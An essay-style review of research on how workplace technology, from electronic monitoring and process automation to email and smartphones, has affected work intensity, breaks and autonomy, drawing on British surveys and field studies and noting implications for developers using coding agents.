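A computer that processes a clerk's transactions can also count them. Zuboff argues in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (1981) that industrial engineers had long wanted perfectly timed work but never quite achieved it, because a supervisor could watch only part of the time. Workers and foremen could make informal arrangements, such as a hard morning in exchange for an easier afternoon. They had much less room for such bargains once a system recorded output second by second.

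Counting people's output makes them work harder only if the count has consequences. Schleifer and Shell list several ways monitoring may cause stress, including work overload, negative feedback from the computer, loss of incentive pay and the threat of losing the job. They expected most of the stress to fall on people who had difficulty meeting the standard. If the standard is 60 forms an hour, a worker who can comfortably process 75 has little to fear from monitoring, but a supervisor can see that a worker whose best is 58 misses the standard every hour.

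A laboratory experiment supports this distinction. *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Social Context* (Aiello and Kolb, 1995) reports on 202 students who did a data-entry task with or without monitoring. Highly skilled students entered more when monitored, but less skilled students entered less. Stress was lowest among students who were not monitored and among those who worked in a close-knit group. Because the students had no wages or career at stake, the experiment is better evidence that monitoring itself causes some stress than of how much it causes in a real job.

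*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) combined 94 samples and found that monitoring increased stress but did not improve performance on average. Employers therefore have little reason to expect monitoring to raise output, though it may still improve some workers' performance and worsen others', as in the students' case.

Monitored workers also learned to protect themselves. At a discount store chain that Zuboff describes, a new system kept sending bill collectors new accounts, however many they finished. Some collectors keyed in work they had not done to hide that they couldn't keep up, unlike Roy's operators, who had concealed how much they could produce. The collectors' managers saw high productivity figures, but monthly revenue did not match.

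Such surveillance may have been less common than it seems. Kling and Dunlop report the sociologist Paul Attewell's view that managers have strong incentives to monitor in principle, but that practical conditions weigh against it in the vast majority of workplaces. A manager whose group invests millions of dollars will care more about the quality of decisions than about saving a few thousand dollars in wages. Close monitoring makes more sense where labour is the main cost and mistakes are unlikely to be disastrous. Call centres fit that description, and economists later treated them as a case of effort-biased technical change, meaning new technology that raises the output of hard-working people more than it raises other people's.

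### The ironies of automation

In a control room, the machine may do nearly all the routine work while a person watches. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examined this arrangement, drawing mostly on research into industrial process control. Designers often automate because they consider human operators unreliable. But they can only automate what they know how to specify, so operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

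Much of the operators' remaining work is monitoring, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

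The other task is to take over when the automatic control cannot cope. By then the operator may be out of practice, because manual skill fades without use. An operator who rarely intervenes also has a poorer grasp of how the process responds. Even a skilled operator needs time to work out the current state of the process, more than an emergency allows. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it.

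Suppose a plant operator handles 100 disturbances a month, of which 90 take ten minutes each and 10 take an hour each, for a total of 25 hours. If automation handles the 90 easy ones, the operator's workload falls to ten hours, but the average case now takes an hour instead of 15 minutes, and the operator practices on a tenth as many cases. The company might then give the same operator two and a half plants to look after, which would bring the workload back to 25 hours, all spent on hard cases.

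Bainbridge also saw that a company can postpone the loss of skill without noticing it, because the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand and rely on what they learned then. Their successors will not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the fewest chances to practise.

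If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or uses more information, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable. A developer who supervises a coding agent may be in a similar position.

The paper makes an argument but does not test it, and it does not imply that automated work is always more intense. Zuboff describes an airline pilot who was bored and angry because he had nothing to do on a good flight. In Karasek's terms, his job had become passive, though it could become high-strain within seconds. People may also create work in response to losing control. A data analyst at a bank distrusted the central system so much that she kept parallel records and repeated calculations by hand, and her reports took almost twice as long as they should have. Checking of this kind can cancel out the time a tool saves.

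Kling and Dunlop describe a different outcome at a paper mill, where a new computer system showed operators what each batch cost in chemicals and other ingredients. Many operators valued the information, experimented with the controls and cut costs significantly. Unlike the operators Bainbridge describes, they still ran the equipment and could see the results of their own decisions.

Kling and Dunlop summarise Wanda Orlikowski's field study of a large consulting firm that gave its staff computer-aided software engineering tools. The tools enforced a fixed order of design steps. The firm trained new recruits less than earlier ones and billed clients at a higher multiple for their work. The recruits liked the tools and did not realise that their jobs had previously required more skill. Some of the more experienced consultants worked around the restrictions when they were short of time, and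 their managers disapproved.

### The law of stretched systems

In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2006), David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study how people work with complex technology, describe a "law of stretched systems", which they credit to the organisational psychologist Larry Hirschhorn. They argue that every system operates at the limit of its capacity, and that when a new tool creates spare capacity, people soon use that capacity to work at a higher tempo and intensity.

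One of their examples is the 1991 Gulf War. The military analysts Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner had found that much of the American forces' equipment was meant to simplify tasks and reduce fatigue. Commanders used the improvements to ask people to do more, faster and in more complicated ways. They had an obvious reason to, because a commander who gives crews more rest while the enemy speeds up could lose.

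Work can also intensify because people come to expect faster results, even if nobody announces a new performance standard. Zuboff observed that managers who had become used to getting a report in two hours instead of two days found any delay intolerable. People who had once accepted waiting up to 24 hours for an answer from a computer were now impatient after five seconds.

But organisations can also lose slack without adopting any new tool. *Tradeoffs in Responses to Work Pressure in the Service Industry* (Oliva, 2001) lists larger school classes, fuller aircraft and shorter hospital stays after surgery as symptoms of an imbalance between demand and supply in services. Cost-cutting or growing demand could cause all of them.

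As stated, the law is very hard to refute. It sets no time limit, so if some spare capacity remains, its defenders can say that nobody has exploited it yet. A testable version could predict the share of saved time that goes back into work within, say, a year:

R = (H₁ − Hₛ) / (H₀ − Hₛ)

Here H₀ is the working time before the tool, Hₛ is the time the same work would take with it, and H₁ is the time people actually work afterwards. If R is 0, people keep all the saved time, and if it is 1, they keep none. If a developer used to work 40 hours, could now do the same work in 28, and actually works 34, R is 0.5. The law predicts an R close to 1.

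For the claims offices, R is about 1.01, taking the teletype group's 437 minutes as the starting point, 310 minutes as the time needed for the same number of interviews, and 439 minutes as the actual time. The starting and actual times are strikingly close, but they come from different people rather than the same people followed over time. Like any measure based on hours, R also misses the loss of pauses.

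Roy's machine shop is a counterexample, at least while the operators could hide their idle hours from management. The law also rests on cases that researchers often chose because the work, such as combat, was dangerous or done under pressure. They would be less likely to study an office where a new system let everyone go home earlier.

For these reasons, the law is better treated as a generalisation from cases, and it should hold only when more work is waiting, someone notices the spare time, and that person has a reason and the power to fill it. The claims offices met all these conditions. An office that issues a fixed number of fishing licences each year has no extra work waiting, so a faster system there is more likely to shorten the working day or eliminate someone's job.

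## National surveys of work effort, 1992–2024

Claims offices and paper mills are individual cases, and researchers may have chosen them because something striking had happened there. National surveys avoid this problem by sampling workers or workplaces at random. In Britain they show a steep rise in work intensity in the early 1990s. *Why Has Work Effort Become More Intense?* (Green, 2002) reports that the share of workers who strongly agreed that their job required them to work very hard rose from 32% in 1992 to 38% in 1997 in the private sector, and from 32% to 44% in the public sector. The cause is harder to establish, because new technology, new management methods, weaker unions and tight public budgets overlapped in time.

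### Effort-biased technical change

Green thought technology was the most important cause. He suggested that recent innovations had been effort-biased, meaning they raised the potential output of hard workers more than that of others. He modelled the idea on skill-biased technical change, a common explanation for employers' growing demand for educated workers. If a new system makes hard work more productive, employers have a reason to look for people who will work hard and pay them for it.

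For example, suppose each worker in a call centre receives six calls an hour, evenly spaced. One worker needs six minutes per call and could take ten an hour, while another needs ten minutes and could take six. The company then installs software that queues callers and connects the next one as soon as a call ends.

| | Calls an hour before | Calls an hour after | Idle minutes an hour before | Idle minutes an hour after |
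|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker who needs 6 minutes per call | 6 | 10 | 24 | 0 |
| Worker who needs 10 minutes per call | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Before the change, the company had no reason to prefer the faster worker. Now that worker handles two-thirds more calls than the slower one. The faster worker's job has also become more intense, even though each call takes as long as before, because the worker has lost 24 minutes of rest in every hour.

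The example assumes that the faster worker just tries harder. If the difference came from skill, the same software would be skill-biased, and a company that only counts calls could not tell whether effort or skill was responsible.

A coding agent could favor either low-effort or high-effort developers. If a developer can start the agent, go for a walk and collect finished work, it helps low-effort developers at least as much as others. But if every result needs careful checking, developers who read each one immediately and start the next task without a pause benefit more.

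Green also argues that computers close the gaps in the working day, because they can deliver the next task the moment a worker is free. He cites a British clothing factory where an automated handling system cut the unfinished work at each stage of production, and with it the pauses workers used to have. In a Japanese factory, lights at each workstation turned green when the worker had time to spare and red when the line had to stop. Managers preferred amber, which meant the worker was close to full capacity.

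Gaps in the workday can also close when people learn more tasks. A machine operator who can do simple repairs no longer rests while waiting for a mechanic. In professional work, managers can't easily dictate the pace, but they can assign staff more clients, and those who care about their standards will speed up to serve them all.

The systems that hand out work often record it too, so employers can monitor effort more closely and tie pay to it. Green could not separate this route from effort bias in his data, but the two may affect pay differently. Pay should rise with effort if employers are competing for hard-working people, but it need not if managers have simply gained more power to demand effort. Between 1992 and 1997, effort rose more in Britain's public sector than in the private sector, yet average public pay fell by about six percentage points relative to private pay. Effort bias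 alone doesn't explain this very well, and Green accepted that it is consistent with growing pressure on public workers.

### A test in 1,934 British workplaces

Green tested his explanation on the 1998 Workplace Employee Relations Survey, a random sample of British workplaces with at least ten workers. Interviewers asked managers how hard people worked there compared with five years earlier. Of the 1,934 managers who gave usable answers, 40% said effort had gone up a lot and 37% said it had gone up a little. Only 2% reported a fall.

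Green then looked at which other changes the managers reported over the same five years. Comparing changes with changes removes permanent differences between workplaces, such as a tradition of hard work. From the results, he calculated how many managers would have reported a large rise in effort if particular changes had never happened:

| Scenario | Small workplaces (under 100 workers) | Large workplaces |
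|---|---|---|
| As surveyed | 39.6% | 44.4% |
| No technical or organisational change | 22.7% | 25.6% |
| Technical and organisational change everywhere | 50.7% | 51.3% |
| No new employee-involvement schemes or increase in performance pay | 31.7% | 42.6% |
| No decline in collective bargaining | 38.8% | 43.6% |
| No increase in temporary, contract or part-time work | 38.5% | 36.6% |

Technical and organisational change makes by far the largest difference, but Green defined it broadly to include new technology combined with new techniques, changes in how management organised the work, and greater freedom for managers to move staff between tasks. This last component, task flexibility, was the strongest predictor. Judging by the model's coefficients, it contributes about 60% of the combined effect in small workplaces and 55% in large ones. In small workplaces, the separate effect of new technology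 and techniques was not statistically significant once the model included task flexibility.

Green treats task flexibility as one way technology intensifies work. That is plausible, but managers can also gain flexibility without new technology, by renegotiating job descriptions or by cutting staff and dividing their duties among the remaining workers. The 23% and 26% are therefore poor estimates of what would have happened without new machines.

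Another problem is that the measure of effort relies on managers' imperfect memories of the past five years. Managers and worker representatives at the same workplace also barely agreed, with a correlation of only 0.10 between their answers. In 81 workplaces, the manager reported no change while the representative said effort had risen a lot.

Green had some grounds for using the managers' answers anyway. Across 12 industries, the average change they reported correlated at 0.68 with the change in separate surveys of workers, and his main results survived when he left out workplaces with large disagreements. Random errors in the answers would mostly make a real link between technology and effort harder to detect. Errors that affect both answers are more worrying, because a manager who remembers the past five years as turbulent may report both more new technology and harder work, whether or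 not one caused the other.

When Green used the worker representatives' answers for both effort and workplace changes, he again found significant links between the two, with new work organisation in large workplaces and task flexibility in small ones. The survey is therefore good evidence that work intensified where employers reorganised it, but weaker evidence that the technology was responsible.

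*Working Still Harder* covers a later period, 2001 to 2017, and avoids the memory problem by comparing workers' answers in successive surveys. Its model attributes 51% of the rise in intensity over those years to four factors combined: effort-biased technology, effort-biased organisational change, a growing need to learn new things at work and the spread of self-employment. Technology alone therefore accounts for less than 51%, and the model leaves almost half of the rise unexplained.

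A simpler comparison also suggests that computers are only part of the story. Green and colleagues pooled the British surveys from 2001 to 2017 and separated jobs in which a computer was essential from all others:

| Share of workers | Computer essential | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Job requires very hard work | 45.9% | 39.4% |
| Tight deadlines all or almost all the time | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| Very high speed all or almost all the time | 27.6% | 26.4% |

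The gap in speed is tiny, although one might expect closer scheduling to show most clearly there. Differences between occupations are much larger. Among state-school teachers, 83% said their job required very hard work, compared with 42% of all workers. The share of nurses who faced tight deadlines all or almost all the time rose from 28% in 2001 to 57% in 2017. Green and colleagues put this down largely to more patients and pupils without enough extra staff, which could have happened without new technology.

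### Fewer breaks in the working day

If computers close gaps in the working day, people should have fewer pauses, and time diaries can test this more directly than questions about effort. In *Trends in Effort at Work in the UK*, Gimenez-Nadal and Sevilla combined six British diary surveys from 1983 to 2015 and selected full-time workers. They counted all non-work time between each person's first and last spells of work, including lunch, as "on-the-job leisure".

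| Average per working day | 1980s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Non-work time at work | 1 hour 22 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Number of breaks | 1.69 | 1.31 |
| Length of a spell of work before a break | 3 hours 19 minutes | 3 hours 54 minutes |

Working time rose in the 1990s and then returned to its earlier level of about seven hours and 24 minutes, so people did the same amount of work with fewer rest breaks. The larger changes came between the 1980s and the 1990s. Leisure before and after work also fell, so workers were probably not skipping breaks to go home earlier.

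The number of breaks fell most in routine jobs, which are the easiest to computerise. In the early 1980s, office clerks took about 0.7 more breaks a day than managers of small businesses, after allowing for differences such as age, education and hours. By 2015 they took about 0.1 fewer than those managers. This reversal is the best evidence that technology was involved, since a general change in attitudes to work would not obviously affect clerks more than managers.

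Gimenez-Nadal and Sevilla also found that breaks became rarer as more workers reported new computerised equipment. This result is much less convincing, because they gave everyone who filled in a diary in the same period the same national average for computerisation, which leaves only five distinct values between the 1980s and the 2010s. With so few values, almost anything that rose steadily over those decades would appear to reduce breaks.

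Diaries also miss the shortest gaps in work. A clerk who waits two minutes for the next call will probably write down "work" for the whole period. The diaries therefore support the view that people took fewer proper breaks, but they can't show whether people also lost the brief pauses Green describes.

### Unions and differences between countries

Work intensified in only some western European countries as computers spread in the 1990s. Green and McIntosh (2000), in *Working on the chain gang?*, built an index of effort from a European survey of working conditions. They found the fastest rise in Britain and very little change in western Germany, Denmark and Greece. Effort was higher in jobs that used computers more often and in jobs more exposed to competition. It rose fastest in countries where the share of workers in unions had fallen most.

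Unions can resist intensification by bargaining over staffing, breaks and pay, or by refusing extra duties, so their decline could be one reason why similar technology might have different results in Britain and Denmark. But comparing a few countries can easily mislead, because those where unions lost members also differed in other ways. Green and McIntosh also found a significant rise in effort that their explanations did not account for.

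In Green's survey of British managers, the decline of unions seems to explain almost none of the rise in work effort. Without any decline in collective bargaining, the predicted share of small workplaces with a large rise in effort drops by less than one percentage point. The effect is this small because bargaining had become less important in only 5% of workplaces over the previous five years, after unions had already lost much of their power in the 1980s. If it had become less important everywhere, the predicted share would have been 47% instead of 40% in small workplaces and 51% instead of 44% in large ones. Losing a union's protection may therefore matter a good deal to the workers affected, even if it explains little of the national trend in those years.

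The figures for technology may also include part of the effect of union decline. Unions once enforced rules about who could do which task. If their decline allowed managers to move staff between tasks more freely, Green's model would include some of that effect under technical and organisational change.

Adascalitei, Heyes and Mendonca (2022), in *The Intensification of Work in Europe*, used a much larger sample, of about 58,000 workers in 27 countries surveyed in 2010 and 2015. Like Green and McIntosh, they found more intense work among people who used computers and other technology. Work was less intense in countries where bargaining agreements automatically extend to employers who did not sign them. Employers there gain less by setting a faster pace than their competitors. Work was also less intense in countries with stricter rules on working time and dismissal.

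Stricter working-time rules may shift some of the pressure onto temporary agency workers, whose work was more intense as the rules became stricter, although the statistical evidence was weak. Differences between countries explained only about 5% of the variation in intensity, so national institutions matter much less than differences between jobs and people within each country.

The changes between 2010 and 2015 are more informative for the argument about technology. Average intensity fell in Germany, Finland, Slovenia and Czechia and rose in the United Kingdom, Portugal, Spain and Greece. German and Finnish employers are very unlikely to have stopped adopting new technology. Adascalitei and colleagues point out that the largest increases came in countries that had deregulated their labour markets and decentralised bargaining after the financial crisis. But those countries had also had severe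 recessions, and in the same data higher unemployment was associated with more intense work, probably because people feared for their jobs.

### Individual users and new systems

Surveys that measure each worker's technology use can better capture individual experience. Chesley (2014), in *Information and communication technology use, work intensification and employee strain and distress*, analysed a representative survey of American employees from 2002. People who used more technology at work reported a faster pace, more interruptions and more multitasking, and these conditions were linked to strain and distress.

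In the same data, personal use of technology at work, such as messaging to arrange who would collect the children, was associated with less strain. In an earlier version of the paper, *ICT Use and 21st Century Employment*, Chesley also reported that job-related use was directly linked to lower strain, apart from its link to conditions that raised strain. Suppose a new system adds three points of strain through interruptions but removes two by making awkward tasks easier. Workers would be one point worse off, and an employer who reduced the interruptions could make them better off than they were before the system.

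In a summary of the research, *Workplace technology use may increase both employees' distress and productivity* (2014), Chesley stresses that the effects on distress were small. The summary also covers a 2008 survey in which about a third of employees said technology made their work more stressful and 69% said it made them more productive. Respondents answered each survey only once, so employers may simply have given more devices to people whose jobs were already hectic.

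Studies that follow the same people before and after a new system arrives avoid much of this problem. In *Changes in Employees' Job Characteristics During an Enterprise System Implementation*, Bala and Venkatesh followed 422 employees in two organisations that introduced SAP software, which links a company's routine business processes. They measured job demands and job control, the two parts of Karasek's model, once before the system arrived and twice afterwards. Average demands and average control both changed substantially, and the changes were highly statistically significant.

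The changes did not follow a straight line. Bala and Venkatesh note that a study with only two measurements cannot detect this, because two points always fit a straight line. A researcher who measured staff once before the system arrived and once soon after could badly misjudge its long-term effect. Their study concentrated on the "shakedown" period just after the launch, when people are still learning the software and dealing with its faults. It had no comparison group that kept the old system, so other events in the two organisations could have caused some of the change.

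Bala and Venkatesh also found that the changes in people's jobs depended on the work processes that came with the software, including how complex, rigid and new employees found them. This agrees with the British workplace survey, in which reorganisation predicted harder work more reliably than new technology did. This suggests that an AI tool's effect on a software team's work intensity will depend heavily on what else the company changes when it introduces the tool, such as the rules for assigning and checking work.

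### The fall in intensity after 2017

The British surveys now cover more than three decades, long enough to compare changes in work intensity with the spread of technology. They also track task discretion, a measure of autonomy based on how much influence people have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and to what standard. Gallie, Felstead and colleagues report the results for discretion up to 2024 in *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, and Green and colleagues report those for intensity.

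| Period | Work intensity | Task discretion |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | Rose until 1997, then levelled off | Fell sharply |
| 2001–2006 | Little change | Little change |
| 2006–2012 | Rose moderately | Little change |
| 2012–2017 | Rose slowly | Fell |
| 2017–2024 | Fell to its 2006 level | Fell further |

In 1992, 21% of men had to work at high speed for three-quarters of their time or more. The share rose to 44% in 2017 and fell to 37% by 2024, reversing about 30% of the earlier rise. Women's work intensity followed much the same path. The share of men who worked more than 48 hours a week also fell, from 22% in 2006 to 14% in 2024, so longer hours did not make up for the slower pace, at least among men.

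These figures contradict the claim that technology always intensifies work. People in Britain reported working less intensely in 2024 than in 2017, though their workplaces used at least as much technology. The years from 1997 to 2006 are almost as strong a counterexample, because intensity barely changed while email and the internet spread through British offices.

The closing of gaps could explain a plateau, because once a day has no gaps left, better scheduling can't remove any more. In the call-centre example, raising the supply of calls from six to ten an hour removes the faster worker's rest, but raising it from ten to 14 only makes the queue longer. This explanation fits the diaries, in which the larger changes came early. It doesn't account for a fall, which requires something else to reduce the pressure or a technology that makes the work itself less demanding.

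The surveys cannot identify that force. There was no round between 2017 and 2024, so the fall could have come before, during or after the pandemic, or 2017 and 2024 could have been unusual years. Employers who struggle to recruit may also be more careful not to drive staff away. Or people's idea of a normal pace may have changed, as Green had earlier worried, and workers who had become used to the speed of 2017 might no longer have described it as high by 2024.

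A lower response rate could also have exaggerated the fall. Half of the people selected in 2017 took part, compared with 32% in 2024. If the busiest people were the most likely to refuse, and did so more often in 2024, the later sample would look less hard-pressed. The researchers adjusted for differences in age, sex, occupation and qualifications, but could not adjust for how busy the people who refused were. Even so, the effect would have to be large to hide a continued rise.

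The share of employees with a high level of discretion fell from 44% in 2012 to 34% in 2024, with no such reversal. The decline affected both more and less skilled workers, but after 2017 it was largest among associate professionals, care workers and sales staff. Consultation does not seem to have made up for the loss. In 2024, 74% of employees said their employer held meetings where staff could express their views, but only 28% thought they had significant influence over decisions that affected their work.

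Technology may have contributed to this loss, for instance through systems that prescribe each step of a task, but the trend alone is no better evidence of that than the earlier rise in intensity was. Intensity and discretion both fell after 2017, which shows that intensity does not always rise when discretion falls, even though Adascalitei and colleagues found that people with little discretion tend to work more intensely.

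Studies of AI tools that measure only the pace of work could therefore miss an important change. A developer whose company decides which agent to use, which tasks to give it and how to check the results may have a calmer day but less control over it. The 2024 survey ended before coding agents came into wide use, so it can't show whether this has happened. It does give later surveys a baseline, with intensity recently falling and autonomy in decline for more than a decade.

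## Email, smartphones and interruptions, 1999–2020

National surveys collect answers from each worker separately, so they reveal little about how colleagues add to one another's workload. In an office, a quick question interrupts the colleague who has to answer it, and an email sent at night may leave the recipient wondering whether to reply before morning. From the late 1990s, researchers followed groups of professionals closely enough to trace these effects. Many of these professionals had a good deal of autonomy in principle but still found it hard to get away from work.

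### The time famine among software engineers

*The Time Famine* (Perlow, 1999) takes its title from the feeling of having too much to do and too little time to do it. Perlow spent nine months with a 17-person software group developing a colour laser printer at a large American company. The company usually took three to five years to develop a product but had scheduled nine months for this one. The division was losing money and counted on the printer to save it.

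Perlow was on site about four days a week and followed each person for at least half a day. The 12 software engineers also kept logs, covering 35 days in total, prompted by a watch that beeped every hour. She then went through each log with the engineer who kept it and asked whether each conversation had been helpful or urgent.

The engineers spent close to 60% of their time working alone, but three-quarters of these uninterrupted stretches lasted an hour or less, and most of those lasted no more than half an hour. On one Wednesday in November, an engineer had only 85 minutes to himself between 8:00 a.m. and 4:50 p.m., split into five periods of at most 25 minutes. He then worked undisturbed until 8:15 p.m., so about 70% of his solitary work that day came after 4:50.

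According to the engineers, 96% of their work conversations helped somebody, but only 10% were urgent, and most of the rest could have waited without harm. The interruptions were also harmful because they were unpredictable. An engineer who got two free hours spent them expecting someone to walk in, and only knew afterwards that the time had been free. Many engineers came in early or stayed late to find quiet, but others did the same, and their stretches of solitary work were generally just as short then as during the day.

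Managers rewarded this way of working. Perlow saw the notes from the confidential meeting where they ranked the division's software engineers, and the comments on all of the top ten mentioned long hours. The note on the engineer in first place read "works 80-100 hours/week". Another engineer moved her early-morning work from her kitchen table to the office after her manager ran into her at the office at 2 a.m. and was impressed.

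Engineers got no such credit for being considerate of their colleagues. When the one engineer who already knew the new technology said that requests for help were delaying his own work, his manager told him to help people in his own time. Another engineer saved up his questions to avoid repeatedly disturbing a colleague. This frustrated his team leader, who wanted the engineer's part finished as soon as possible.

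Managers also tended to ignore a problem until it became a crisis. One engineer asked in September for a $5,000 support line for software she did not know how to use. Managers agreed in December, after she had spent four months working out most of the answers herself.

Perlow describes the result as a "vicious work-time cycle". An urgent request delays an engineer's planned work, which then becomes urgent too. To finish it, the engineer interrupts colleagues who can help, which delays their work. Everyone works longer hours, and managers take this as a sign of commitment.

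This was a single group with an extreme deadline and little training in the technology, so some of the crises would have happened even with the most considerate colleagues. The engineers also had no new tool that made them faster, so the study can't show where saved time goes. But it suggests that in a team like this, if a developer finished early with the help of an AI tool, a colleague or manager would soon bring them other work.

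### Three rounds of quiet time

Perlow and the engineers then set aside hours when nobody was supposed to interrupt anyone else. After each round, the group's 17 members compared their productivity with what it had been before the trial.

| Period | Rule | Rated their productivity above average |
|---|---|---|
| First round | Quiet until noon, three days a week | 59% |
| Second round | Conversations from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. every day, quiet at other times | 41% |
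| Third round | Same as the first | 65% |
| One month later | Engineers organised it themselves | 47% |

The third round repeated the first rule, which was a good check on whether the engineers had merely lost their enthusiasm by the second. If they had, the third round should have gone no better. Several engineers preferred a single block of quiet in the morning, and some thought people respected quiet time more because there was less of it. The engineers had also learned to plan ahead by collecting what they needed from colleagues before the quiet period began.

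In a group of 17, though, these percentages amount to ten, seven, eleven and eight people. The best and worst rounds differ by four engineers who changed their answer, and all of them knew what the trial was for.

The printer launched on time, only the second product in the division's history to do so, and the division's vice president credited quiet time. This is weak evidence because there was no similar team without quiet time for comparison. The change in the managers is more interesting, as the software manager, who had been among the greatest sceptics, came to think he could define a task and leave people to do it without constant inspection.

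Quiet time may have made the working day more productive without making it shorter. Perlow did not report whether hours fell, and the engineers filled in their logs too carelessly during the trial for her to use them. One engineer wrote that he could now do things during the day that he would normally have put off until late evening. He may then have gone home earlier or spent the evening on the next task.

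Six months after the launch, quiet time had mostly disappeared. Perlow argues that the trial had changed the timetable but left the crises and rewards as they were. It probably also mattered that she was no longer there every week to remind people what they had agreed.

### How a convenience becomes an obligation

*Laptops in the Living Room* points out that factory machines and desktop computers tied work to a place and helped keep it separate from home. Mobile email removed that limit. *The Autonomy Paradox* (Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates, 2013) found that individual professionals used mobile email devices to gain control over where, when and how they worked, but that their combined use raised expectations that reduced that control.

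The process starts with people using their phones for their own convenience. A consultant might take hers to her daughter's football match so that she doesn't have to stay at the office in case a client writes. When a message arrives, she answers within ten minutes because it is easy and puts her mind at rest.

Once she chooses to work anywhere, her client and colleagues learn that they can reach her on a Saturday. As more people in the firm become reachable on Saturdays, they all come to expect a quick reply. Leaving the phone at home now looks careless, so she has to keep an eye on it wherever she is, even on Saturdays when nobody writes.

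No one orders the consultant to answer. Mazmanian and colleagues trace the pattern to a conflict between professionals' wish for autonomy and their commitment to colleagues and clients. A blog post by Kolb (2013) quotes their observation that professionals did not describe the outcome as an encroachment and considered it indispensable to being flexible and accountable. If surveyed, these professionals could therefore say that they had control over their work.

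The evidence is qualitative, based on what professionals said about their use of the devices. *CrackBerries*, an early report by Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates, describes 69 interviews: 27 with the entire staff of a small venture capital firm, 22 at a law firm with 270 lawyers, eight with spouses and 12 with other investment professionals. The interviews lasted between half an hour and two hours. The researchers had also begun to review one or two days of each person's messages.

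Most of these users associated the device with relief from stress. They could catch problems early and felt that they were monitoring the office, rather than the office monitoring them. But they also expected others to read their messages within hours and felt growing pressure to be available themselves, though they did not think their own use contributed to it.

In *CrackBerrys*, a talk about a firm that had used BlackBerrys for four years, Yates (2014) reported 48-hour email logs showing that people checked for messages very often but usually answered in batches. Counting the emails they sent in the evening would therefore miss much of the burden, which was having to watch for messages. Some spouses had woken at 3 a.m. to find their partners checking.

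Interviews can show how people explain a habit, but they can't show how common it is or how much time it takes. The interviewees were also well-paid professionals with demanding clients, and many travelled for work. People whose pay and prospects don't depend on impressing a client have less reason to answer messages during their free time.

### Why each person replies quickly

An example from game theory shows how people can keep up a habit they would all prefer to drop. Ana and Ben work for the same client. If both leave evening emails until morning for a week, each gets 10 points. Anyone who replies at night loses 3 points for lost rest. If only one of them replies at night, that person also gains 5 points in reputation and the other loses 5.

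| | Ben waits until morning | Ben replies at night |
|---|---|---|
| Ana waits until morning | Ana 10, Ben 10 | Ana 5, Ben 12 |
| Ana replies at night | Ana 12, Ben 5 | Ana 7, Ben 7 |

Ana gets more points by replying at night whether Ben waits (12 instead of 10) or replies (7 instead of 5). Ben faces the same choice, so both reply at night and get 7 points each, although each would get 10 if both waited. The client hasn't had to demand night replies, much as household standards rose without an employer to demand it.

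Let c be what a person loses by replying at night, and g the reputation that the faster person gains and the slower one loses. If g is larger than c, replying is the better choice whatever the other person does, so individual restraint works badly. If Ana alone stops replying at night, she drops from 7 points to 5.

Agreeing to wait may not be enough either, since each could gain 2 points by breaking the agreement. The agreement can last if Ana and Ben expect to keep working together and would notice a late-night reply, because whoever broke it would gain 2 points this week but lose 3 in every week that followed. Their manager could also make waiting easier by no longer praising midnight replies. If that lowers g to 2, waiting is better for Ana whether or not Ben replies.

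The example has only two reply speeds, but the expected reply time can keep falling. If a reply usually takes four hours and everyone tries to take a quarter less time than usual, the norm falls to three hours, then to two and a quarter, and to just under one hour after five rounds. This resembles a ratchet, except that no manager raises the target.

The example also leaves out the benefits of speed. If a client's problem would get worse overnight, an evening reply helps the client as well as moving reputation from one colleague to the other, and a rule against such replies could do harm. Unlike Ana and Ben, who can see the whole table, the professionals in the interviews did not connect the pressure with their own emails. That probably makes the habit harder to break, because people who don't think they contribute to a problem have little reason to change.

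### One device, two departments

*Understanding the BlackBerry* (Mazmanian, 2009) followed the lawyers and American sales staff of a footwear and clothing company from the introduction of the device through more than three years of use. Management had given both groups the same device. If mobile email inevitably reduced autonomy, it should have done so for everyone who used it heavily, in either group.

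Both groups reversed their opinion of the BlackBerry, so a study of only the first few months would have misjudged their eventual views. According to *Rethinking 'reachability'* (2011), an article from the University of California, Irvine, the lawyers welcomed the device at first, but by the end almost all of them resented it and complained that people expected them to be available outside working hours. The sales staff had resisted it but came to appreciate it. Men and women, both senior and junior, said it gave them more personal time because they could deal with email on the road and no longer came home to dozens of messages.

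Mazmanian (2013), in *Avoiding the Trap of Constant Connectivity*, attributes the difference largely to what people assumed about their colleagues. The lawyers assumed that everyone used the device in the same way, while the sales staff assumed that habits varied. A lawyer who assumes that her colleagues all check their email at night can read a slow reply as neglect. A salesman who believes that some don't check can't conclude this, so a slow reply does less harm to anyone's reputation, which means that g in the example is smaller.

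The two groups differed in their work as well as their assumptions. Sales staff spent much of the day travelling, and the device let them use time that had been hard to use before. Lawyers at their desks already had email all day, so a BlackBerry mainly added email in the evening. With only one group of each kind, we can't tell how much of the contrast came from shared assumptions and how much from the work. But the comparison does show that the device alone didn't determine the outcome.

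### Email as a cause of overload and as a symbol of it

People who feel overwhelmed at work often blame email. Barley, Meyerson and Grodal (2011) tested this in *E-mail as a Source and Symbol of Stress*, using quantitative and qualitative data. They found that people felt more overloaded the more time they spent handling email, but also felt better able to cope the more email they processed.

These two findings can both be true. Working through 60 messages on a Sunday evening uses up the evening, but it also clears the inbox for Monday. Checking email can be both a burden and a way of staying in control, which helps explain why people who complained about email kept checking it.

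Barley and colleagues found no evidence that email made people feel overloaded by making them work longer. People with a lot of email seem to have felt overloaded for some other reason.

Part of the reason was that email had come to symbolize everything people had to do, because it was so visible and so bound up with worries about keeping others waiting. This distracted them from other sources of overload. For instance, someone who has spent six hours in meetings may blame the 40 emails that piled up in the meantime, even though the meetings used up the day.

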